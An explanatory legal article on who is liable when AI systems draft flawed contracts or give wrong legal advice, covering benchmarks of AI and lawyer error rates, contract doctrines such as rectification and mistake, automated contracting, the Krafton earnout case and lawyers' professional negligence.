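# Who Is Legally Responsible for Errors in AI-Drafted Contracts and Legal Advice

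## The parties, the documents and the kinds of loss

The United States, England and Wales, the European Union and China have no separate body of law on who bears the loss when an AI system gets a contract, a will or a point of law wrong. Courts there mostly apply rules that predate the technology, namely contract law, negligence law, the duties of lawyers and the rules on defective products.

JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes a UK survey from the winter of 2025–26 in which 1,428 of 3,287 people reported a legal dispute in the previous two years. Of those with a dispute, 16.3% had asked an AI chatbot for help. Companies and the lawyers who advise them also use AI for routine agreements.

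### The parties

The user is the person or firm that asks an AI system for a legal document or legal advice and acts on the result. Some users deal directly with the developer, the company that builds and supplies the model. For example, a landlord who asks ChatGPT for a lease is dealing with OpenAI. Other users buy from a deployer, a business that offers AI drafting or advice, usually with another company's model.

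A lawyer who drafts with AI is also a user, but owes a client professional care. The counterparty, the other side to the agreement, may well gain from the mistake. An error can also harm outsiders who never bought, used or signed anything. If a will is invalid, for example, a daughter whose father meant to leave her his house gets nothing, or less than he intended.

### Four ways the output can fail

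An AI can state the law wrongly. The most notorious errors are hallucinations, which are confident but false outputs, such as an invented case or statute. Less striking mistakes can do as much harm. When the British consumer group Which? tested six chatbots, two failed to correct a mistake about ISAs (tax-free savings accounts with a yearly limit) and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules. The best of the six scored 71% for reliability, according to MLex's *Meta AI, ChatGPT among AI chatbots giving risky advice* (2025).

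A document can be valid but contain a term that doesn't match the deal the user or the parties wanted. People make this mistake too. LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) describes a drafting test in which one task called for a 10% penalty clause. A lawyer typed 9%, while every AI tool got the figure right.

An AI-drafted contract can leave out a term. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (Narayanan and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a clause that limits a supplier's liability to the fees paid but omits exceptions for fraud, confidentiality and infringement of intellectual property. Omissions are hard to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong. AI legal advice can have gaps too. In a test for *Artificial Incompetence?*, a student Note published in the Southern California Law Review in January 2026, ChatGPT advised fictitious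 clients on a standard commercial lease. It recommended renegotiation to individuals less often than to companies and nonprofits, and the changes it recommended to individuals were smaller.

A document can also fail on a formality. In England a will needs two witnesses, both present when the maker signs it or acknowledges the signature. Even if the AI's text is flawless, the will may be void because the user signed it alone. Usually nobody discovers the mistake until the user has died and can no longer sign again.

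These failures need different checks. Any competent lawyer can compare a statement of law with the statute, but only someone who knows the deal can tell that a clearly written, valid clause caps the wrong thing.

### How often AI gets it wrong, and how often lawyers do

On the tests that include lawyers, AI tools have done about as well as the lawyers or better. The research group LegalBenchmarks.ai gave 30 real drafting tasks to 13 AI tools and to in-house commercial lawyers with ten years' experience on average. As LawSites reported in September 2025, the lawyers produced a reliable draft, one that was factually accurate and legally adequate, 56.7% of the time. The AI tools averaged 57%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 73.3%, the best lawyer scored 70%, and the weakest tool scored 44%.

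So roughly four drafts in ten fell short, whoever wrote them, though not always in the same way. In scenarios with high legal risk, the specialised legal tools gave an explicit warning in 83% of their outputs, and the lawyers gave none. But only a lawyer copied the complete party details from a screenshot.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared four AI products with lawyers on about 200 questions of US law. Lawyers were accurate 71% of the time and the products between 79% and 81%, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The test also measured more than accuracy, and performance fell by 11 points on average when a question involved the law of several states. The results do not include the three largest legal research platforms.

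Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* reports a blind test in which 16 professors judged answers to 40 student questions on contract law. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as pedagogically harmful, compared with 12% of those written by fellow professors. The professors were judging harm to students' learning, and a client who relies on a wrong answer in a live deal stands to lose more than a student does.

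Narayanan and Singh tested four small models, closer to the cheap end of the market and of a kind that suits high-volume drafting. The models wrote nearly 9,000 clauses in 22 categories, and each prompt targeted one of 34 known types of failure. Each clause received the grade of its worst defect, so good grammar could not make up for an unlawful term. Of the clauses, 23.9% were ready to use and 22.9% were problematic or potentially unenforceable, a share that rose to 27.2% in consumer contracts. In contracts between businesses, limitation of liability was among the hardest clauses to get right. These percentages are rough, because AI models did the grading, including one of the four under test, and people checked only about a tenth of the output. The study also did not give lawyers the same test for comparison.

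The strongest models of late 2026 get nearly everything right but seldom complete a task without missing something. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, publishes tests in which a model works through a file of documents and passes only if it meets every item on an expert's list. *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes one such task. The model receives a heavily negotiated services agreement, old drafts, emails and the company's negotiating rules. It must decide which of the other side's new demands to accept, resist or refer to a human, and it fails the task if it misses one.

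Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Argon first in November on Harvey's 120 private tasks, which cover a range of legal work. The model met 96.3% of the criteria and passed 27.1% of the tasks. A high score on individual criteria is compatible with a low pass rate. If each item on a list has an independent 3.7% chance of being wrong, a list of 35 items will have no errors about 27% of the time (0.963³⁵ ≈ 0.27), and a contract does not have to be long to have 35 points that matter.

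Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* is stricter, failing a tool on any task where it hallucinates something that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 leads with a pass rate of 20.8% and averages 0.03 such hallucinations per task. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met slightly more of the criteria but averaged 1.68 hallucinations. The best tools, then, now rarely make things up and are more likely to miss a requirement. Neither ranking includes lawyers, so a pass rate of 20% or 27% is not evidence that a lawyer would do better.

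Human review also seems to miss many errors before contracts are signed. Spellbook's *Humans Hallucinate Too. 60% of SEC-Filed Contracts Contain Errors* covers 3,019 agreements that public companies filed with the US securities regulator between 2005 and 2026. Six in ten had drafting issues, many of them minor. Ninety-four issues, about three for every hundred contracts, were serious enough to change the meaning badly for at least one side. One loan agreement put the borrowing limit at $1,560,000 in words and $1,750,000 in figures. In another filing, notes worth about $1 billion had no interest terms.

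Spellbook had a commercial reason to find mistakes, because it sells AI contract tools, and it used its own software to count them. Its figure of three in a hundred also isn't comparable to the 22.9% from Narayanan and Singh, who graded raw drafts, whereas Spellbook counted defects that remained after negotiation and signature. Spellbook looked only for errors visible in the document itself, so it would have missed a clause that was clear and consistent but not what the client had asked for.

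### An invented example: the design firm's cap

In an invented case of that kind, a design firm agrees to do a job for a client for $40,000. It pays for an AI contract service that runs on another company's model. The firm asks the service for a liability cap, a term that sets the most one party can owe the other. It wants its total liability capped at its fee, but the draft caps only its liability for indirect loss. The firm does not notice, and both sides sign.

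The firm then breaks the contract, and the client suffers $400,000 of direct loss. Direct loss follows from a breach in the ordinary course, such as the cost of having defective work redone. Indirect loss arises from the client's special circumstances, such as an unusually profitable deal that fell through. Since the cap does not apply to direct loss, the firm owes the whole $400,000. Under the clause it wanted, it would have owed $40,000, so the drafting error has cost it $360,000.

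In this case the firm is the user, the contract service is the deployer, the company behind the model is the developer, and the client is the counterparty. The failure is a term that does not match the deal. The $360,000 figure is based on the assumptions that the client would have signed the wider cap and that a court would have enforced it. If the client would have refused, the error may have cost the firm little or nothing.

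### Why the AI itself cannot be liable

An AI is not a legal person, so the firm cannot sue it, and it cannot owe a duty or own money.

Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for an employee's wrong even when the employer was careful. If a junior employee of the contract service had carelessly drafted the cap, the service could have been liable on that basis. Because an AI drafted it instead, there is no wrongdoer for whom the service could be liable. The claimant has to find a broken promise or a careless act by a person or a company, such as choosing an unsuitable model or failing to test it. The American position is similar. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of its user, not as an agent.

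The fullest treatment for England is the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) published on 7 July 2026. Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) describes the taskforce as an initiative of LawTech UK with support from the Ministry of Justice. Its chair at the time was Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls, the senior civil judge in England and Wales. Matthew Lavy KC led the drafting team, with Iain Munro, Richard Munden, Lucy McCormick, Isabel Barter and Jacob Turner. The statement covers unintended harm and excludes some related subjects, such as how an AI can form a contract.

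The UKJT statement is not law, and the law firm Mills & Reeve quotes the statement's caution that it "is not intended to be legal advice". It may still carry weight, because few AI liability cases have reached the English courts and, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes, English judges have adopted earlier UKJT statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) sets out the drafters' two qualifications on vicarious liability. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses AI. Some duties are also non-delegable, meaning that whoever owes them remains responsible for the result even after handing the work to someone or something else. The examples are an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to its patients. Both concern bodily safety, so they are not close analogies for a badly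 drafted cap.

### Contract, tort and purely financial loss

Claims against people and companies come mainly from contract or tort. Contract law enforces what a party promised, while tort law imposes duties whether or not anyone promised anything. The most important tort here is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that causes foreseeable harm. Whittaker, who sat on the UKJT drafters' expert group, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the drafters expect losses within an AI supply chain to be divided mainly by contract. The design firm has a contract with the service, but if it has none with the developer, it needs another ground for a claim against the developer.

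Strict liability, unlike negligence, does not require the claimant to prove that anyone was careless. A contractual promise can impose strict liability. If the service had promised a clause that capped all liability, it would be in breach however carefully it had built the product, whereas it would break a promise to use reasonable care only by being careless. The best-known form of strict liability is for defective products, but in England it currently covers only physical goods, as Whittaker explains, and it exists mainly for injury and damage to property.

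That last limit points to the largest obstacle in this field, which is that the firm's $360,000 is pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. Courts are much more reluctant to award damages for it in negligence than for injury or property damage. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), a contractor carelessly cut the power cable to an English steelworks. The Court of Appeal allowed damages for the metal spoiled in the furnace and the profit on that metal, but not for the profit lost on four more melts that the works could not carry out while the power was off.

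One reason is that a single careless statement can cost an unlimited number of people money. In *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), where a lender relied on an accountant's report of a company's finances, the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". That worry is greater with a model that drafts for millions of users. Judges also reason that people in business can protect themselves by contract beforehand, whereas a pedestrian has no chance to agree terms with a passing driver.

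This barrier varies by country and has exceptions. American states apply their own versions, called the economic loss rule. German law has a comparable restriction, while French law in principle has none. In England and the United States, the main exception is negligent misstatement, which is liability for careless false information on which someone reasonably relied. It usually requires a close enough relationship between the person who gave the information and the person who lost money by it. A client can generally show such a relationship with a lawyer. A user who has never dealt with the developer will find it harder, and the daughter in the will case did not rely on any statement.

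## The user: bound by a flawed agreement or misled by flawed advice

The design firm's client can collect its $400,000 under the signed contract without mentioning AI. The firm bears that whole loss unless it wins a second claim, against the contract service or the developer. Most users are in the same position, so they usually ask first whether they can get out of the flawed document.

### What a signature commits the user to

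In England the starting point is *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934). A café owner signed an order form for a cigarette machine without reading the small print, which took away her rights if the machine did not work. It soon jammed, and the court held her to the form because she had signed it. American courts reach much the same result by imposing a duty to read what one signs. Neither rule depends on who wrote the text, so a user who signs an AI's draft unread is bound by it as the café owner was by her form.

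Fraud and misrepresentation are exceptions to the rule that people are bound by what they sign. In *Curtis v Chemical Cleaning* (1951), a shop assistant told a customer that the receipt she was signing excluded liability only for damage to beads and sequins. It actually excluded liability for all damage, so the cleaners could not rely on it after they stained her wedding dress. The exception depends on who gave the wrong explanation. If a counterparty sends an AI-written summary that misdescribes the contract, the user may have a good defence despite having signed. If the error came from the user's own chatbot, the counterparty did not mislead the user and can enforce the contract.

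Saying that they meant something else does not help users either. In 2024, the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts rejected an employer's argument that a mistaken severance figure meant no contract had been formed, because Massachusetts applies an objective standard to contract formation. Courts also interpret a contract's words objectively. In Delaware, Vice Chancellor Will (2026) gave the purchase agreement in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* the meaning that a reasonable outsider would take from its text.

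A court can correct an obvious slip by interpreting the contract. The agreement in that case, for a deal worth $500 million up front, had "dishonestly" where it needed "dishonesty", and Will read it as the right word. English judges can correct more than typing errors. Shaw-Mellors's *Rectifying Rectification* describes *Chartbrook v Persimmon* (2009), in which a landowner and a house builder disagreed about a payment formula. On one reading the builder owed £4,484,862, and on the other £897,051. The House of Lords chose the lower figure, although two lower courts had chosen the higher. A court can do this only if the wording is clearly wrong and it is clear what the parties must have meant.

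The design firm can't meet that test, because a cap that covers only indirect loss makes sense as written and a stranger reading the contract would see nothing to correct.

### Who counts as the drafter

If wording has two reasonable meanings, a court may prefer the one that is worse for whoever supplied it. In the United States, the Restatement (Second) of Contracts applies this rule against the party who "supplies the words". That description fits a user who puts an AI's text into a contract, even if the user wrote none of it. The service and the developer are not parties to the contract, so a court cannot read the clause against them. If each side's AI has rewritten the clause, the rule has much less effect, since neither side clearly supplied the final wording.

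English judges give the rule little weight between businesses of similar bargaining power, and many commercial contracts exclude it. The rule matters more for consumers. Legislation in the EU and the UK requires courts to read an unclear written term in the consumer's favour, and China's Civil Code reads standard terms against the party that provided them. A letting company that gives hundreds of tenants a standard lease drafted by ChatGPT therefore bears the risk of any ambiguity in it.

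### Correcting a mistake that both sides made

Reformation, which English lawyers call rectification, changes the document itself. The user has to prove with strong evidence that the document fails to record what the parties agreed. New York Appellate Digest's *Mutual Mistake* quotes New York's rule, a "heavy presumption" that the signed agreement reflects the parties' true intention.

Rectification ordinarily corrects a mistake that both sides made. In England, the party asking for it must show that the two sides shared an intention on the point, that they had outwardly expressed their agreement, that the intention lasted until they signed, and that the document did not reflect it because of a mistake.

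*FSHC v GLAS* (2019) shows how a court can rectify a document that doesn't match what the parties intended. As part of a financing in 2012, a parent company had to give lenders security over a shareholder loan. Its lawyers noticed in 2016 that it had never done so, and the parties signed two deeds to fill the gap. Nobody realised that the deeds also imposed additional, much heavier obligations on the parent. The trial judge found that both sides had meant only to provide the missing security, and he ordered rectification. The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal. An AI draft can go wrong in the same way, by looking sound but doing more than anyone asked for.

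The Court of Appeal also decided whose intention counts. In *Chartbrook*, Lord Hoffmann had suggested that a court should ask what a reasonable observer would have thought the parties intended. As Shaw-Mellors explains, the Court of Appeal kept that objective test for cases where the parties already had a binding contract and then wrote it down wrongly. Where they had only been negotiating, the court required an intention that both sides actually held, partly because an objective test could let rough early notes override a carefully written contract. The law firm Wiggin adds that each side must also have understood, because of what passed between them, that the other shared that intention.

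A user's saved prompts are therefore limited evidence. If the design firm typed an instruction to cap its total liability at its fee, the record is good evidence of what the firm wanted, but not of what the client wanted, because the client never saw it. An email in which the client accepted a cap at the fee would be much stronger evidence.

### A mistake that only one side made

If only one side was mistaken, the other can normally hold it to the document, unless the other side knew of the mistake. *Court orders reformation of settlement agreement* (Kelly and Nilles, 2026) describes *Cahoon Capital v. Ross*, a Massachusetts case in which two business partners settled a dispute. They agreed to mutual releases, meaning that each would give up all claims against the other, but after several rounds of revision, the final document released only one of them.

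The disadvantaged partner and his lawyer missed the change. The other side's lawyer noticed it and told his own client but not his opponent, and he gradually came to think it might have been deliberate. After a two-day trial, the court reformed the agreement to make the releases mutual. It held that the lawyer had an ethical duty to point out the mistake, relying partly on a 1986 American Bar Association opinion. The court made the correction even though the disadvantaged partner had been careless and everyone involved was sophisticated. The case did not involve AI, but its reasoning would cover a clause that an AI dropped between drafts.

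English courts apply a similar test, requiring the other side to have known of the mistake, kept quiet and stood to gain. Knowledge includes deliberately looking away, but not mere carelessness. Simmons & Simmons' *Developments in contract* describes a case in which one side changed two key terms and sent the new version in tracked changes under a bland covering letter. The court concluded that the sender must have known the recipient had missed them, because the recipient had already refused changes that would have cost it much less.

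Review software will complicate the question of what the other side knew. Suppose the design firm's client ran the draft through its own AI tool, which flagged the cap as oddly narrow. If an employee read the warning and said nothing, the firm has a case much like *Cahoon*. If nobody opened the report, it is hard to say that the client knew, unless it deliberately avoided looking.

So the result for the firm depends almost entirely on what the client believed. If emails show that both sides had agreed to a cap equal to the fee, a court can correct the clause, and the firm owes $40,000. The court can do the same if the client noticed the mistake and said nothing. But if the client read the clause and took it for the firm's offer, the firm owes $400,000, however clear its instructions to the AI were. A successful correction would also leave the firm little to claim from the contract service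 beyond its legal costs.

Some other legal systems let a party cancel a contract for mistake where a common-law court would enforce it. German law lets people rescind if they were wrong about the content of their own declaration, but they must act without undue delay and compensate the other side for losses from relying on the contract. People who sign without reading, and with no particular idea of what the document contains, generally cannot claim to have been wrong about it. In China a party can ask a court to rescind a contract made under a serious misunderstanding, but it normally has only 90 days from when it knew or should have known of the problem, which may not surface until a dispute years later.

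Since 1982, an English statute has allowed courts to rectify a will that fails to carry out its maker's intentions because of a clerical error or a failure to understand the maker's instructions. The Supreme Court used this power generously in *Marley v Rawlings* (2014), after a husband and wife had each signed the other's will. Whether an AI can "fail to understand" instructions within the meaning of the statute is an open question. If it can, the daughter whose father's AI left out the gift of the house might get the will corrected. The power would not help her if the will lacked a witness.

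### When software concludes the contract

The design firm at least had a chance to read the draft. When programs make and accept offers, their users may not get that chance. Legislatures and courts have mostly treated a program's acts as those of whoever uses it.

In the United States, the main text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted. It recognises a contract formed by two programs even if no person reviewed the result. Section 10 gives narrow relief for errors. If the parties agreed on a security procedure for catching errors and only one followed it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too.

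Section 10 also protects a person who makes an error while dealing with another party's program, if the program offered no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return whatever arrived, and not have benefited from it. Someone who orders 1,000 chairs instead of 10 from a website with no confirmation screen can use this rule. If a company's own AI agent makes the same error, the ordinary law of mistake applies instead, because this rule covers only errors made by humans.

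The leading decision on how the law of mistake applies to trades between programs is Singapore's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, in which Menon (2020) gave the majority judgment. The case concerned 13 cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market price. Quoine ran an exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its own pricing program, which then could no longer get outside prices and stopped placing orders. As the remaining orders ran out, the exchange's software wrongly classified two customers who had borrowed ether as unable to repay it, and bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

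The only offers left were from B2C2, a trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that his software would keep running if the market emptied. The customers' accounts paid 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the customers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 must have known it. But neither side's people knew the trades were happening. Menon therefore looked at the programmer's state of mind, from the time of programming until the contract, and asked whether Boonen had set the price knowing that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it and intending to profit from that. The trial judge had found that he had not, and the majority agreed. It also held that the customers had made no mistake about a term of the contract. They had wrongly assumed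 that the exchange would work properly, which is a mistake about the circumstances. The trades stood, and Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by reversing them.

Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He thought a court applying equity, the body of rules that softens the strict common law, should also be able to ask whether it is fair to keep the benefit of a mistake once it has come to light. His approach suits automated trading better in one respect, because the people involved usually learn of the error only after the trade. The majority thought that parties who had chosen to trade by algorithm, with no right to review the results, had accepted that risk.

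Menon's test also relied on the software being deterministic, which means that the same input always gives the same output. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* covers the harder case of systems that lack this property and run with no human in the loop. If a language model negotiates a price, no programmer chose that price. A court could still examine the instructions and limits the user set and what the user learned while the system was running, but it would have much less evidence than Boonen's figure of 10 provided.

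The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It covers such systems but has no legal force until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out. A user cannot escape attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected. According to the accompanying guide, the drafters considered a rule on how to establish a user's state of mind but left the matter to judges.

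Under Article 8, which is optional, the other party may not rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. This is easier to satisfy than Menon's test because it doesn't require anyone to have set out to exploit a mistake. It would do little for the design firm, even if two AI agents had negotiated the whole contract, because the client would have had no reason to suspect that an ordinary-looking cap would surprise the firm. Users will also find it harder to say that they could not have expected an error as the error rates of AI drafts become better known. The Model Law does not affect any claim the user has against the company that supplied the system.

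### Acting on advice: the Krafton case

A user who acts on an AI's advice can breach a contract, even though the advice itself doesn't create one. The other party can then sue the user without showing where the idea came from. The judgment in *Fortis v. Krafton* records an example in unusual detail.

Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million and promised the sellers up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. The studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, kept operational control, and Krafton could dismiss them only for "Cause", as defined in the contract. By May 2025 a new game was nearly ready for release. Krafton's finance team forecast that the extra payment would be $191.8 million, about twice what the company then thought the studio was worth.

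Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, wanted to avoid paying. Maria Park, the company's head of corporate development, told him the game did not seem to be in such bad shape, which would make the point debatable in court. On 2 June she warned that dismissing the managers, even with cause, would probably not cancel the payment and could bring a lawsuit. Kim turned to ChatGPT, whose answer was also that the payment would be difficult to cancel. He later deleted the chat, but his message complaining to Park about the answer survived.

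Kim then asked what to do if the two sides could not reach a deal. ChatGPT produced a strategy that included presenting the dispute to fans as one about quality, locking down the studio's publishing rights and access to its code, and preparing materials for a legal defence. According to Will, Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month. It took control of the studio's account on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, and on 1 July dismissed all three managers for planning to release the game too early.

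In court, Krafton dropped that reason and argued instead that the founders had secretly cut back their work and that all three managers had downloaded company files. The only relevant ground of Cause was an "intentional act of dishonesty", which Will read as requiring an aim to deceive. Krafton had long known about the founders' reduced roles, and the managers had taken the files to protect the studio's work. In March 2026, Will held that Krafton had broken the contract both by dismissing the managers and by taking over operational control.

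Will reinstated Gill with authority over the game's release and ordered Krafton to restore access to Steam. She also extended the deadline for earning the extra payment by 258 days, the length of Gill's absence, to 15 September 2026. The sellers could extend it by another six months. She left any award of money to a second phase of the case.

The court held Krafton, the user, to its contract. OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, was not a party, and Will did not have to decide whether the chatbot had given bad advice or whether anyone besides Krafton should pay for it. To recover its losses from OpenAI, Krafton would have to bring a separate claim and overcome the company's terms of service. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, a plaintiff other than the user is suing OpenAI, partly on the theory that ChatGPT practised law without a licence.

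*Krafton* is weaker evidence about false advice than it may look, because ChatGPT's first answer was close to what Park had told Kim, and Kim asked for a plan anyway. A user who had relied on an invented statute would get more sympathy, but the other party to the contract would still be entitled to its remedy.

The case also shows that a user's conversation with a chatbot about getting out of a contract may become evidence for the other side. Will quoted the chatbot's strategy at length. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* points out that privilege, the right to keep legal advice confidential, did not protect the strategy because Kim did not obtain it through a lawyer.

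### Penalties for relying on software

For more than two decades, tax law has dealt with people who blame their software. An American taxpayer who underpays still owes the missing tax, and often a penalty of 20% of the shortfall. The penalty does not apply if the taxpayer had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. Relying on a competent human adviser who had all the facts can meet this test.

Relying on a program usually does not excuse a taxpayer from a penalty. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court upheld a penalty against a man who had blamed his tax software, saying that such software "is only as good as the information one inputs into it". In *Lam v. Commissioner* (2010), it refused to accept even accidental misuse of TurboTax as a defence. But in *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), a taxpayer who had left out some income through an isolated data-entry error escaped the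 penalty.

These taxpayers had mostly given the program wrong or incomplete information. An AI can misstate the law even when the user gives it every fact correctly, and the remark in *Bunney* does not apply to that kind of error. The taxpayer is then more like someone whose accountant made the mistake. A court would still have to decide whether it was reasonable to treat a chatbot as a competent adviser, which could depend on how well such tools perform by then. The taxpayer would owe the tax itself either way.

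Courts can also penalise users directly, even those who have a lawyer. In *Pauliah v. University of Mississippi Medical Center*, the judge ordered the client to pay $1,000 and the lawyer $4,000 after AI-generated falsehoods went into a court filing.

### When the user's own carelessness reduces a claim

A user who has paid the counterparty may try to recover the money from whoever supplied the AI's output. The supplier is likely to reply that the user should have checked it. In England this is the defence of contributory negligence, and a 1945 statute allows a court to reduce the damages by whatever share it thinks fair. The UKJT statement analyses AI harm under existing English law, which includes this statute.

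If the design firm proves that the contract service was careless, and the judge finds the firm one-third to blame for signing without studying the cap, its $360,000 claim falls to $240,000. But if the service had given a strict promise that the clause would cap all liability, an English court would not reduce the damages for breach of that promise. It can reduce damages for breach of contract only when the supplier's duty was to take reasonable care and negligence law would have imposed the same duty anyway.

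Most American states also reduce a negligence claim in proportion to the claimant's fault, and a few bar it altogether. Carelessness can defeat a claim for negligent misstatement before a court considers how to divide the blame, because the user must have relied on the statement reasonably. Someone who bases a large deal on a single unchecked chatbot answer may not meet that requirement.

It is harder to say how much checking to expect of the firm. Only the firm knew what cap it wanted, which counts against it. But it bought a drafting service because it lacked legal skill, and a design firm would not typically know the difference between direct and indirect loss. Courts do not usually blame clients for failing to correct their lawyers' drafting. A provider that sells its service as a replacement for a lawyer will have trouble arguing that its customers should have caught the error. A user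 can expect a larger reduction in damages if it has an in-house legal team or ignored a specific warning about the clause.

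## The lawyer: professional negligence when AI did the drafting

Suppose the design firm had sent the contract service's draft to a lawyer, who read the cap and approved it. The firm would still owe its client $400,000, but the lawyer would be much easier to sue than a software company. To win a claim for professional negligence, which Americans call legal malpractice, the firm must prove four things: that the lawyer owed it a duty of care, that the lawyer breached that duty, that the breach caused a loss, and how large the loss was.

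### Duty

Lawyers rarely dispute that they owe a duty to a paying client. The contract between them includes a promise, usually implied, to use reasonable care and skill, and English and American courts recognise a similar duty in tort. Courts are usually reluctant to compensate pure economic loss, but they allow the client's claim because the lawyer has taken responsibility for the client's financial interests and the client relies on that.

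Using AI does not change this duty. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a summary of the UKJT statement, repeats its example of a radiologist, who owes the patient a duty of care whether or not software helps to read the scan. Under Chinese law, the law firm must pay compensation and can then recover it from the individual lawyer in cases of intentional wrongdoing or gross negligence.

### Breach: what the lawyer has to check

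A lawyer must take reasonable care but does not have to produce a perfect document. Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* sets out the English test, which comes from two medical cases. Under *Bolam* (1957), professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their profession accepts. Under *Bolitho*, decided forty years later, the profession's opinion must also withstand logical analysis.

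That addition matters if lawyers fall into the habit of approving AI drafts unread. In *Edward Wong v Johnson Stokes & Master*, a 1980s appeal from Hong Kong, a lender's solicitors paid its money to the other side's solicitor, who promised in return to send the documents later. Solicitors in Hong Kong commonly did this. The other solicitor disappeared with the money, and the Privy Council held the lender's solicitors negligent because the risk was obvious and easy to avoid.

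The leading English judgment on lawyers' use of AI is *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), which concerned invented cases in court documents. In a passage quoted in Kennedys' *AI*, Dame Victoria Sharp wrote that lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work, for example to advise clients. The duty therefore extends beyond the courtroom. The Bar Council's *AI in law* records that the court also considered the popular shortcut of telling the tool not to answer unless it is sure, and did not think this materially reduced the risk.

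American judges take much the same view. Kevins (2026), in *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.*, did not believe a New York lawyer who denied using AI, but held that false citations were misconduct either way. The lawyer's supervisor told the court that he did not really know how to use AI. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026), the judge counted the supervisor's failure to keep up with the technology as incompetence. *Cassata* was about court sanctions, but a client suing for negligence could make the same points.

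English guidance is consistent with *Ayinde*. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) holds solicitors accountable for work that others do on their behalf. Solicitors Journal's *Generative AI and the Irreducible Duty* reports that the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, tells them to check AI output against reliable, authoritative sources. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* quotes the view of the UKJT's drafters that a court will probably find professionals negligent if they do not oversee AI output. The drafters also expect a professional to investigate an AI system before using it for clients, make sure someone has tested it for the task, and be able to explain broadly how it works.

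The main American guidance is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued in July 2024. The committee advises that a lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can and cannot do, but not technical expertise. How much the lawyer must review depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who wants AI summaries of many contracts could read a sample of the contracts in full, compare them with the tool's summaries and, if the summaries are accurate, rely on the tool for the rest. But the committee does not allow a lawyer to leave matters of professional judgment to the tool alone.

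Opinion 512 interprets ethics rules. Breaking an ethics rule does not by itself entitle a client to damages, but courts in many states accept a violation as evidence that a lawyer fell below the standard of care. English judges use professional guidance similarly, together with expert evidence of what competent lawyers do.

Most of this guidance concerns invented cases. A lawyer can check a citation in a minute, but can't look up whether a liability cap is the right one. The design firm's lawyer had to know what the firm wanted, compare the clause with it, and ask what the firm would owe if the job went wrong. Checking for omissions is harder because the lawyer needs an independent idea of what the contract should contain. Sampling may be adequate for a thousand summaries, but it is a poor way to check a single contract because even the best models still miss something in most tasks.

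The firm should be able to prove breach on these facts. A cap that leaves out direct loss is a basic error in a commercial contract, and a lawyer who knew that the firm wanted to limit its total liability should have noticed it. If the firm had never mentioned a cap, breach would depend on whether a competent lawyer would have raised the subject.

Supervisors must also review the work. In *Cork v Smith*, a 2026 High Court case, a junior lawyer at Pinsent Masons asked an AI which rule allowed the court to release a liquidator from liability. Gatehouse Chambers' *The Ghost in the Machine* (2026) describes how the AI's output included an invented rule and repeated warnings to check the wording. The lawyer did not check it. A senior associate and a partner then approved the letter to the court without looking up the rule. According to the Law Gazette, they did not know how the junior had used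 AI. Their ignorance would not help the firm in a negligence claim, because a firm is vicariously liable for a careless employee even if it can't be vicariously liable for the AI.

### When not using AI could be negligent

The UKJT also concluded that professionals can be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* lists the UKJT's three examples: a radiologist who does not use a highly effective and reasonably priced system for detecting tumours, an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud among more transactions than people could check, and a solicitor who does not advise a client to consider an AI-assisted tool for reviewing a large volume of documents.

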